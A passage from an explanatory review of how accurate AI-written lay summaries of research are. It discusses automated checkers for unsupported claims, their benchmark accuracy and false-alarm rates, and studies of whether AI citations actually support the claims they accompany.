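Sim and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the summary and others that an AI had. Neither this label nor participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it made a difference to how many accepted the false detail. The label may have had no effect because it gave readers no reason to doubt one sentence more than another.

More explicit warnings have had mixed results. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. A banner warning of this tendency slightly lowered trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how much its advice influenced people. That experiment concerned advice rather than summaries. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a study of a university chatbot, cites research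 suggesting that warnings about false information help people detect hallucinations.

Highlighting is more specific, because it marks the sentences that need checking. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 12 people in Japan. GPT-5 wrote documents about fictional companies, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge, and then answered queries about them. The researchers planted up to two errors in each answer. Participants had five minutes to read each answer and complete a three-question quiz, and could click a button to open the source documents. Each person worked through 20 answers with each type of display.

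| Display | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradictions and unsupported additions | 87.5% |
| Different colours, with brief explanations | 86.9% |

Highlighting in two colours cut the share of wrong answers from 21.9% to 12.5%. All three kinds of highlighting clearly worked better than no highlighting, but the experiment was too small to rank them reliably. The 78.1% accuracy rate is not a detection rate, because 37 of the 100 texts contained no planted error.

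Participants ranked the version with explanations as the most useful, although they did no better with it. They also seem to have checked the sources less, opening them about 9 times per 20 texts, compared with about 12 times with two colours alone, but the statistical evidence for a difference is weak. Some participants said that the explanations let them answer at once. If this pattern is real, a checker that explains its verdicts could make people rely on it instead of the source.

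The benefit of highlighting also depended on an unusually good detector. GPT-5 flagged all 104 sentences with errors and wrongly flagged only 19 of the 501 sound ones. But GPT-5 had written the material itself, and real errors are probably harder to find than planted ones. In a final round, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels on half the texts. Participants answered 78.6% of the questions about those texts correctly, compared with 90.0% for the correctly labelled texts. The two sets of texts differed, so harder questions may explain some of the gap, but unreliable highlighting could plausibly cancel the benefit.

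### How much harm has anyone measured?

There is little measured evidence that faulty summaries of sound sources harm readers. No study described here tracked whether an unsupported claim in a summary affected a lay reader's decision about treatment, money or the law. The closest evidence is wrong answers in tests, such as those about the doctors' notes, and individual cases, such as the participant in Chan and colleagues' study who came to believe that ineffective childcare programmes worked.

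Shopping studies come closer to measuring behaviour. People were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading one written by a person, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. But a summary's tone or selection of points could produce this effect without any false statement, and experts have not verified customer reviews.

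The errors may cause harm even though none has been measured. Researchers can't ethically give patients false medical summaries to see whether they stop taking a drug. Outside studies, a doctor who meets a misinformed patient seldom knows which text the error came from.

Researchers have rough estimates of how many summaries contain errors, and small experiments give some idea of how many errors readers miss, but nobody has measured how often a missed error changes a decision. The amount of harm depends heavily on that rate. Suppose that a quarter of lay summaries contain an error, that readers miss nine errors in ten, and that one missed error in a hundred changes a decision for the worse. About 2 readers in every 1,000 would then make a worse decision. If one missed error in ten had that effect, the figure would be about 2 in every 100.

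## How well can software detect unsupported claims?

The best published checkers catch about three quarters of the unsupported claims in a standard benchmark, but they also wrongly flag nearly one in five supported claims. The benchmark covers news, meetings and chatbot answers, but not lay summaries of research. Lay summaries are harder to check because they reword the source heavily and add background that it lacks. Researchers have mostly tested older checkers on them. When unsupported claims are rare, even a very accurate checker can flag more supported claims than unsupported ones.

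### The standard procedure

Checking usually takes four steps. The software splits the summary into atomic claims, finds the passages in the source that bear on each one, judges whether they support it, and combines the verdicts. The basic score is

supported claims ÷ all claims.

The drug A summary makes three claims, but its score depends on how the checker treats partial support and background.

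| Rule | Lowers blood pressure in older people | Helps prevent strokes | High blood pressure strains the heart | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial support counts in full | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Partial support counts as half | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Partial support counts for nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial support counts as half, and background has its own score | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 for claims about the trial, 1 for background |

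Chan and colleagues scored their personalised summaries using the rule in the last row. *CARE* (2026), a safety system for medical summaries, also has a "partial" label for claims that broaden the source's scope or certainty without adding wrong facts. The blood-pressure sentence fits that description.

A summary can get a high score and still contain a serious error. If the model added three accurate sentences about the number of participants, their ages and the length of the trial, the score in the first row would double to 0.67, even though the stroke sentence would still be there. The score also doesn't account for omissions, so a summary consisting of one accurate sentence gets a perfect 1.

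Some errors come from splitting the source before checking it. Many checkers can read only a few hundred words at a time, so the software cuts a long source into chunks and accepts a claim if any chunk supports it. Suppose the drug A report gives the participants' ages in one section and the 6 mmHg result in another. No single chunk then supports "Drug A lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg more than a placebo in people aged 60 to 75", although the report does. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, ran one checker on whole documents and again on chunks. When a claim drew its wording from more than one chunk, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts from "supported" to "unsupported" in 8 of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%.

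### Four kinds of checker

Entailment models are usually small and fast. SummaC, a widely used example, compares each sentence of the summary with each sentence of the source. AlignScore compares each summary sentence with chunks of the source and averages the scores of the best matches.

Question-answering checkers turn each claim into a question and search the source for the answer. For the claim "Drug A helps prevent strokes", the software would pick out "strokes" as the expected answer and generate the question "What does drug A help prevent?" The claim fails if the source gives a different answer or none. This makes the verdict easy to inspect, but a weak answering model might still pick "strokes" from a statement in the source that nobody measured strokes, and the claim would pass.

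Model judges are the most flexible, since a developer can change the standard by rewriting the prompt. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) lists three known biases from earlier research: judges can favour longer answers, text they generated themselves, and answers in a particular position. Some also interpret numbers too literally. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3, added as a second judge to reduce bias between models of the same family, often marked claims false because they contained rounded figures. The researchers corrected this by changing the prompt. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), researchers planted growing numbers of factual errors in answers, and model judges tracked the increase less reliably than more explicit methods.

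Sampling methods don't need the source. The software asks a model for several summaries of the same text and treats a claim as suspect if only some of them contain it. In the invented probabilities from earlier, one drug A summary in five uses "prevent". If one summary contained the stroke sentence and the software generated four more, there would be an 82% chance that at most one of the four repeated it. But the method can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, and it would also flag the heart sentence if only some summaries included it. When the source is available, comparing the claim with it is a more direct test.

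### How accurate are current checkers?

The main public benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 sets of claims that people have checked against documents. It ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Random guessing scores 50%.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report an average of 79.5% for their own system, the highest published by mid-November 2026. The system asks commercial models from different companies about each part of a claim, and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The best single model, nimble-v4-max, is effectively tied with it. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, and outsiders cannot rerun the system. However, they finalized it before running the test and published its verdict on all 29,320 claims.

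The table compares GauntletScore with one of its component models working alone.

| Test set | GauntletScore: supported claims accepted | GauntletScore: unsupported claims caught | One model: supported claims accepted | One model: unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | 81.9% | 77.2% | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| News summaries of several sentences | 95.0% | 57.9% | 97.4% | 36.8% |
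| One-sentence news summaries | 64.9% | 85.0% | 76.5% | 75.1% |
| Summaries of interviews | 91.3% | 58.1% | 97.7% | 47.1% |
| Summaries of meetings | 88.1% | 72.7% | 97.3% | 64.7% |

On three of the four kinds of summary, both checkers caught a smaller share of the unsupported claims than their average. They did worst on the longer news summaries, where GauntletScore missed 24 of the 57 that contained an error and the single model missed 36. A typical summary in that set is mostly right but has one wrong detail, such as a time or a quantity, which a checker can overlook if it judges the whole text at once. Checking sentence by sentence accounted for about half of the cases that GauntletScore got right and the single model got wrong. Hobbs and Hinson point out that a plain-language trial summary with one wrong dose would pose a similar problem, but they have not yet tested their system on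 trial reports.

General-purpose models can also detect many unsupported claims. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for an AI company, gave 495 claims from the benchmark to GPT-6 Astra and to Jev, a model that returns a verdict and a probability without writing any text. The two models' balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 73.8% and 73.3%, but GPT-6 Astra accepted 14% of the unsupported claims and Jev accepted 23%. Checking a thousand claims cost $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra and about five cents with Jev. Telling GPT-6 Astra to reason harder made almost no difference. These scores are not comparable with GauntletScore's 79.5%, because the sample was small and some of its 11 parts contained only four to eight unsupported claims.

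Checkers with similar scores can also flag different claims. Godbole and Jia compared two of the leading checkers of 2024. In 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the flagged claims were flagged by both. A developer who used only one checker to study a model's errors would therefore miss some of them.

A checker with good average accuracy can also be weak on the claims that matter most. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims from chatbots' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. The models checked the claims against web pages, so the result may not carry over to summaries. If it does, checkers would be less accurate on a trial's main finding than on supplementary details.

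### Why lay summaries are harder

Many checkers rely partly on shared wording. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by how many of their word pairs also appeared in the source. Checkers wrongly rejected more of the supported claims that shared little wording with the source, and they caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries that shared a lot. Lay summaries are likely to lead to both kinds of error. "People who took the drug had lower readings than people who took a dummy pill" is accurate but shares few phrases with the drug A report. "Drug A lowered systolic blood pressure by 6 mmHg" nearly copies the report but changes the result by leaving out the comparison with placebo.

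*Towards Understanding LLM Generated Biomedical Lay Summaries* (Salvi, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) compared two checkers with human ratings of how well summaries agreed with their abstracts.

| Model | Human rating (1 to 5) | SummaC | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 4.84 | 32.3 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.40 | 47.9 | 81.4 |
| BioMistral, with extra training | 4.23 | 54.5 | 79.9 |
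| GPT-4 | 4.15 | 34.0 | 75.7 |
| BioMistral, prompted only | 3.94 | 82.3 | 87.7 |

Both checkers gave their highest score to the model that people rated lowest, and vice versa. The checkers were not necessarily wrong, though. The prompted version of BioMistral often repeated the abstract or left out crucial information. Copied sentences agree with their source, but the human scale also took off points for missing details. The two raters were computer science undergraduates who had studied biology only up to tenth grade, and they rated summaries of just 15 sampled abstracts. Still, a publisher who chose a model by the checkers' scores would have picked the one whose summaries the raters found least suitable for lay readers.

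*FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a better test, with more summaries and more knowledgeable raters. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca each wrote lay summaries of 115 trial abstracts. Two senior medical students rated how accurately the summaries described the participants, treatment, comparison, outcomes and results. They also marked any added information and judged whether it was correct. At least one addition was wrong in 31% of GPT-4's summaries, 38% of Llama 2's and 7% of those by Alpaca, which mostly copied the abstracts. In one case, the aim of a study in rats was to test whether the drug raloxifene prevents diabetes from weakening bones. Llama 2 wrote that the drug "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones", presenting the study's aim as a finding.

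A GPT-4 judge that first extracted the key facts about the trial from both texts matched the students' ratings most closely. Its scores had a correlation of 0.63 with theirs, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4 without that step, 0.41 for two question-answering checkers and 0.35 for AlignScore. Without the extraction step, GPT-4 often gave inaccurate summaries high marks. But it ranked the three models in the same order as the students did, and it showed no sign of favouritism, rating Alpaca's summaries above its own. A checker may therefore be good enough to compare models but too unreliable to approve a single summary. The students also gave their lowest mark to missing information, so some of their disagreement with the checkers may again be about omissions.

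Joseph and colleagues did not test the checkers on the added information, but You and Guo later did. They took 88 of the summaries in which every addition was correct and deleted the sentences containing those additions. This raised AlignScore by about 5% and the score from QAFactEval, a question-answering checker, by 6%, so both had been penalising correct background. Deleting incorrect additions from 60 other summaries also raised the scores, which suggests that the checkers penalised additions in general and could not reliably distinguish true ones from false ones.

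### Checking background against other sources

You and Guo designed PlainQAFact to check the two kinds of content differently:

1. A small classifier labels each sentence as a simplification or an explanation.
2. For each explanation, the software retrieves short passages from 18 medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.
3. One language model picks out key phrases from the sentence, and another writes a question that each phrase should answer.
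4. An answering model looks for the answer in the abstract. For an explanation, it can also use the retrieved passages.
5. The software measures how closely each answer matches the original phrase, then averages the results over the whole summary.

One summary mentioned limits on sugar-sweetened drinks in schools. For the question "Limits to the availability of what in schools?", a retrieved passage gave the answer "nutrient-poor or high-sugar goods", which the software accepted as a match. Another summary correctly described a contraceptive patch as a small, thin, adhesive square, but the sentence got a low score because the software retrieved a passage about dressings for skin grafts.

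The next table shows how often each checker scored an accurate text higher than an inaccurate one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test | PlainQAFact | QAFactEval | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole summaries by people, some with planted errors | 96.4% | 96.4% | 99.2% |
| Only the explanations from those summaries | 83.3% | 79.3% | 88.7% |
| Summaries written by models | 66.1% | 81.6% | 75.7% |

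Adding the reference works to the abstract improved PlainQAFact's figure from 72.7% to 81.0% for sentences that the classifier labelled as explanations. On whole summaries, however, PlainQAFact did no better than QAFactEval, which uses only the abstract.

The high figures come from an easy test. GPT-4o created the inaccurate versions by changing a number or a name, or by adding "not". Such changes usually contradict the source, but real unsupported claims may not. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in judging errors it had written itself.

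The last row is more realistic because it uses the model-written summaries that doctors checked in Fang and colleagues' study. PlainQAFact may have done little better than chance on these, since its result is compatible with anything from 49% to 82%. Only 33 of the texts were inaccurate, and You and Guo attribute nearly half of the errors in a sample to faulty labels in the data. They also found that PlainQAFact itself often failed to pick out numbers as key phrases. If it skipped "6 mmHg" in a summary of the drug A trial, it would not check the main result.

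Sorting the sentences adds another risk, because the classifier agreed with the human labels on only 77% of test sentences. If it labelled the stroke sentence as an explanation, the software would search for evidence in textbooks, where it would find plenty about blood-pressure drugs preventing strokes. The sentence could then pass, even though the trial never measured strokes. Outside references can be used to check whether a statement is plausible or true, but not whether this trial found it.

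### A checker that missed the main problem

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tested an entailment model on a larger scale. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 200 completed trials from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov: 146 on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on type 2 diabetes. Each model wrote separate summaries for healthcare providers, patients and payers (the organisations that decide which treatments to fund), for a total of 1,800. The prompts told the models to use only the trial record. The entailment model then estimated the probability that the record supported each sentence, and Williams averaged these probabilities for each summary.

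One annotator also scored 51 summaries on six qualities, from 1 for a clear fault to 3 for full faithfulness. Unsupported claims were the most common fault and had the worst average, at 1.55. The accuracy of results and figures came next, at 2.29, while selective reporting and the handling of statistics both averaged about 2.7. The entailment score correlated weakly with the annotator's overall score (r = 0.30) but not with the score for unsupported claims (r = −0.058), even though entailment checkers are designed to find such claims.

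According to Williams, entailment measures whether a sentence is consistent with the record, so a plausible invention gets a normal score because it contradicts nothing. That would be true of a checker that looked only for contradictions, but an entailment model also has a "neutral" label for sentences that the record neither supports nor contradicts. Applying that label to the stroke sentence would lower its entailment score. If inventions scored as well as supported sentences, the model was failing to label them neutral when it should have.

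The low scores suggest instead that the entailment model often missed support that was there. Average entailment was only 0.16 to 0.25 for all three summarising models. Taken literally, this means that the trial records supported few of the sentences, which is hard to reconcile with the annotator's fairly good marks for statistics and selective reporting. If sound and invented sentences both score close to zero, the average is no use for distinguishing them.

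Several features of the study could have caused this. The entailment model was small, and developers usually train such models on short passages, whereas Williams gave it the whole trial record at once. The results came last in the record, so if the software cut off long records, it would have dropped the results first. Averaging also reduces the effect of each error, because one invented sentence in a ten-sentence summary can lower the score by at most a tenth.

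The human scores are also uncertain, because a single annotator produced them and their consistency can't be checked. With only 51 summaries, the true correlation could lie between about −0.33 and 0.22, which rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. The study is a good reason not to use this model in this way, but it is much weaker evidence against entailment checking in general.

Williams also tested whether adding related research would make the summaries more faithful. Software placed ten related abstracts before each trial record, and the summarising models were instructed to use them only as background. Average entailment rose by 0.0125, and the share of sentences scoring above 0.5 rose by 1.3 percentage points. These increases are tiny, though too consistent across 1,800 pairs of summaries to be chance. The scores also came from the same entailment model that had failed to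 track unsupported claims. Nobody annotated the new summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether the abstracts reduced such claims or gave the models more material to add.

### How many alarms are right?

Suppose a checker catches 90% of unsupported claims (its sensitivity) and accepts 95% of supported ones (its specificity). The share of its alarms that are right also depends on how common unsupported claims are:

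correct alarms ÷ all alarms = (0.90 × rate) ÷ (0.90 × rate + 0.05 × (1 − rate)).

The table applies this to 1,000 claims at two rates, 11% and 1.5%. The first comes from the audit of Google's AI Overviews. The second is close to the rate in a study Williams cites, in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries.

| | 11% unsupported | 1.5% unsupported |
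|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 110 | 15 |
| Unsupported claims caught | 99 | 13.5 |
| Supported claims wrongly flagged | 44.5 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 22% |

The checker is equally accurate in both columns. When the rate of unsupported claims is lower, there are far fewer of them to find and slightly more supported claims that the checker could wrongly flag. Many sound summaries would also get false alarms. If the checker's mistakes were independent, a summary with 13 supported claims would have a 49% chance of at least one. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker.

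The checker is still useful for the claims it accepts. If 1.5% of claims (about 1 in 67) are unsupported before checking, only about 1 in 600 of the accepted claims would be unsupported.

Real checkers seldom reach 90% and 95% together. At GauntletScore's average rates on the benchmark, about 35% of alarms would be right if 11% of claims were unsupported, but only 6% would be right if 1.5% of claims were unsupported. Its results on the longer news summaries show how much specificity matters. About 10% of those summaries contained an error, and 33 of its 58 alarms (57%) were right because it wrongly flagged only 5% of the sound summaries. The tradeoff was that it missed 24 errors. The judge in the AI Overviews audit did much better, with people confirming all 60 of the flagged claims they checked, so performance on one task is a poor guide to performance on another.

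False alarms also inflate published error rates. The imaginary checker would flag 6.3% of claims when only 1.5% were unsupported, about four times the true rate. The same could happen on leaderboards. Hobbs and Hinson quote hallucination rates from Vectara's October 2026 ranking. The newest models of four leading companies had rates from 6.5% to 19.2%, and the older GPT-4.1 had 5.6%. If the detection software wrongly flagged 5% of sound summaries, most of GPT-4.1's apparent hallucinations would be false alarms.

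Anyone who knows a checker's sensitivity and specificity can correct for this. For the imaginary checker, subtracting 0.05 from the flagged share and dividing the result by 0.85 gives the true rate. But both sensitivity and specificity change with the kind of text. Godbole and Jia found that the same checker could overestimate the error rate on one dataset and underestimate it on another. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4 Turbo's estimate was up to 13 percentage points too low for single claims and up to 30 points too low for whole summaries. Godbole and Jia therefore advise comparing a checker's verdicts with human judgements on the same kind of text it will be used on before relying on the checker. To do this, a publisher of lay summaries would need experts to label a sample of its own summaries, including some with real errors.

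## Do citations make a summary checkable?

Citations can make checking much faster, but unlike automatic checkers, they only point to the evidence and leave readers to judge whether it supports the claim. In a 2026 audit of research assistants, nearly all the links from leading models worked and most led to a page on the right topic, but for most of these models the cited pages supported only about 40% to 60% of the claims. Some newer systems link every sentence to an exact passage and can guarantee that the passage exists, but not that it supports the sentence.

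### What a citation can establish

A citation can fail in four ways. Suppose the lay summary of drug A links "Drug A helps prevent strokes" to a passage in the trial report. The link might be broken or invented. The passage might be about something else, such as the trial's funding. A passage about strokes couldn't support this claim either, because the report mentions strokes only to note that nobody measured them. Even when a passage supports a claim, the model may not have used it, since a model can write a sentence from memory and then find something to cite.

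When the user supplies a single source, the source clearly exists and most of its passages are at least roughly on topic. The reader then mainly needs to know whether the cited passage supports the claim.

Researchers usually measure support with two scores. **Citation recall** is the share of claims that their citations fully support. **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support at least part of their claim. This invented summary makes five claims and has six citations, each to a section of the drug A report.

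| Claim | Sections cited | Fully supported? | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg more than a placebo in people aged 60 to 75 | Results, Methods | Yes, by the two together | 2 of 2 |
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | Methods | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The trial included 412 people | Methods, Funding | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Drug A helps prevent strokes | Limitations | No | 0 of 1 |
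| High blood pressure strains the heart | None | No | – |

Recall is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%, and precision is 4 ÷ 6 = 67%. The two scores can differ widely. If the summary kept only its citation for the length of the trial, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 20%. Neither score measures how much the reader has to read. Citing the whole report for every claim would leave recall at 60%, but readers would have to find the evidence themselves.

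### Broken and invented links

Assistants that search the web sometimes cite pages that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from 10 models and research assistants. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links didn't work. For 3% to 13% of the links, the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, also had no copy of the page, so the system had probably made up the address, although the archive misses some real pages. In a separate test across 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine failed, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

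Software can fix most bad links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their links and let them correct the bad ones. Afterwards, only 0.4% to 1.8% of the links looked invented, although the tool could not classify another 10% to 20%, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors.

Details of a reference can also be wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the model on orthopaedic guidelines and found that only 49.34% of its references matched the PubMed record in every detail. Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article, and more than 60% of the answers were wrong (Nolan, 2025, *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*). Neither test examined whether the sources supported any claims.

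### Do the cited pages support the claims?

The main evidence on medical answers comes from SourceCheckup, software that splits an answer into statements and uses a model to judge whether the cited sources support each one. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it to test seven models on 800 questions, producing 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

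Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an earlier version of the researchers' test, with five models. A statement passed if any source in the response supported it, which is more lenient than citation recall. The judge agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. In one failure, a model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator. The link it cited led to a real page on the right topic, but that page discussed only another type.

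Questions based on a Reddit forum where lay people ask doctors for advice had the worst results. GPT-4 with web search fully supported only 30% of its answers to them, compared with about half overall. The researchers conclude that models do worst for the people who most need the information. But the forum questions often lacked a clear answer and drew on several areas of medicine, so the lay wording may not be the cause.

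Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested separately whether a cited source exists, whether it is on topic and whether it supports the claim. They asked 14 models to research questions on the web and write reports with citations. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
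| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column may make the citations look worse than they are. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no citation of its own, but the citation may have been for the last sentence only.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The drop suggests that citations in a summary of one supplied source would be more reliable than those in a long research report, though the study did not test such summaries.

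Citation precision depends on the product as well as the model. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine search and research assistants in August 2025. GPT-5's citation precision was 79.1% in deep research mode but only 31.4% in ordinary web search. These figures are rough, because a model judged whether sources supported the claims, and its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators.

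### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

Better answers do not necessarily come with better citations. The *New York Times* asked Oumi to test Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches. Oumi sells tools for building AI models, including ones that check claims. The searches used questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions. Oumi ran the test in late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in early 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

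The share of Google's AI Overviews that were correct rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. These figures imply that the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Oumi's own report gives 39% for the later version.

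For Oumi's original report, software saved each overview along with the web-page fragments that its links pointed to. One model checked whether the overview had answered the question correctly. Oumi's own checker, HallOumi++, then assessed whether the fragments supported each claim, and found support for 67% of claims in the Gemini 3 overviews.

Google rejects the findings. In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a spokesperson objects that the study used one AI to grade another, that the benchmark is full of errors and that its questions are unlike real searches. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version of the benchmark are within about 3% of their SimpleQA scores. Oumi also checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, and reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives on 25 accurate overviews. These results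 are encouraging, but the sample is very small.

Errors in the benchmark's answers could distort the 91%, but they hardly affect whether a page supports a claim. The objection about the questions is stronger, because OpenAI chose ones that at least one model had got wrong. Oumi also acknowledges that Gemini may have used text outside the linked fragments. If the paragraph after a fragment supported a claim, the checker would still have marked the claim as unsupported. This may partly explain why Oumi's rate of unsupported claims is three times the 11% that Xu and colleagues found when they checked whole pages.

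These problems affected both rounds, so they don't easily explain the rise. Longer overviews might explain it. If each claim had a 10% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, going from five claims to eight would raise the share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim from 41% to 57%, with no change in the error rate per claim. Oumi's report doesn't give the overviews' lengths. A change in how Google chose the linked fragments could have had a similar effect.

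### Did the model use what it cited?

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model produces an answer first and then finds a passage to cite for it. To test for this, they had a model answer questions from a set of passages, copied a few words of each answer into another passage, and asked the question again. If the citations reflected where the answer came from, the planted words should not have affected them. Command R+, a model trained to cite documents, cited the altered passage up to 57% of the time.

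Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a much smaller model in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). The model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the cartoon instead. Such switches occurred for 9% to 15% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained further, with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall. The model and the scoring both differed from those of the earlier study, so it isn't clear why the rates were so much lower than 57%.

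The test shows that a model may choose citations by matching words, but it doesn't show that the model wrote the answer from memory. A cited passage can still help a reader confirm a claim, even if the model didn't use it to write the claim. Word matching is riskier when the claim is unsupported. In the drug A report, the passage that best matches "Drug A helps prevent strokes" is the note that nobody measured strokes. A reader who only glances at the note will see the word "strokes" and may think it supports the claim.

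### Tying sentences to passages

*LAQuer* (2025) explains that a common prompting method produces citations that point to an entire document. In a summary of one source, such a citation gives the reader no more information than the title does. The designs in this table produce more specific citations.

| Design | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Links to single sentences, with software rejecting invalid ones | The cited sentence exists | It does not support the claim |
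| Quotations inserted by software | The reader sees the source's exact words | The quotation leaves out a qualification that follows it |
| Passages selected before writing, with software recording them | Each summary sentence has a recorded passage | The summary sentence goes beyond the passage |

Links to the relevant passage helped readers greatly in Kambhamettu and colleagues' study of doctors' notes. But linking to the smallest possible passage is not always best, because the evidence for one claim may be spread over several sentences. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) cites research in which requiring models to cite single sentences made their citations worse.

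A model that writes out a quotation word by word can alter it or make it up, as some assistants apparently did in the EBU's study of news answers. Software can prevent this by pasting in the original text of a passage that the model indicates. Anthropic offers developers a citation service that returns the exact position of the cited text in the source. Pasted quotations can still be selective. If the drug A report stated that the drug "lowered blood pressure, but more people who took it felt dizzy", an accurate quotation could stop at the comma and leave out the dizziness.

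In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), a model first marks the relevant parts of the source and then writes only from those parts. This method comes closest to making a citation a record of what the model used, because the rest of the source no longer guides the writing, though the model can still add things from memory. The method cut the time people needed to check facts by almost half.

Guan's system, which summarises several news articles at once, combines this approach with quotations that software can verify:

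1. A model splits each article into atomic claims and copies out a quotation as evidence for each.
2. Software finds the quotation in the article and records its position. If nothing matches closely enough, it discards the claim.
3. The system groups claims that mean the same thing and selects the most important and best supported.
4. A model writes the summary from the selected claims and ends each sentence with their labels, which software converts into positions in the articles.
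5. An entailment model checks whether those passages support the sentence. The system repairs or deletes sentences that fail.

Steps 2 and 4 guarantee that every sentence leads to a real passage, however badly the models perform. Whether the passage supports the sentence depends on the other steps, which can all fail. For instance, the model may misread a passage in step 1, or the entailment model may accept an unsupported sentence in step 5. Guan also tested a version that used the same claims but added the citations after writing. Citing first provided the guarantee but did not improve accuracy. The full system cut the time people took to check each claim by a factor of 3.4, but the tests used news rather than lay summaries of research.

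Systems that require a source passage for every sentence have particular difficulty with lay summaries, because much of the background in these summaries is not in the source. Such a system would have to leave "High blood pressure strains the heart" out of a trial summary or link it to a passage that doesn't support it. A publisher could instead cite a textbook for that sentence and label it as background, so that readers don't mistake it for a finding of the trial.

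### Can a lay reader judge the passage?

Few readers open the sources, and those who do may not be able to tell whether a technical passage supports a plain sentence. Suppose the summary of another invented trial states that a drug "reduced the risk of stroke" and quotes the report: "hazard ratio for stroke 0.92 (95% CI 0.78 to 1.08)". A hazard ratio below 1 means strokes occurred at a lower rate in the group taking the drug, so a reader who looks up the term may think the quotation proves the claim. Most patients, unlike a statistician, would not notice that the range in brackets extends above 1, which means the result is also compatible with no benefit or a small increase in risk.

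*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on health misinformation, notes that readers may also lack the time, language skills or database access to check a source. They already have a convenient answer before they can check it. The article adds that a source can support a claim and still be unsuitable for a particular reader. The linked drug A report might confirm every figure in the summary, but an 85-year-old would still have to work out that the result may not apply to her.

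Exact passages and quotations are therefore likely to help an expert who checks the summary before publication more than they help lay readers.

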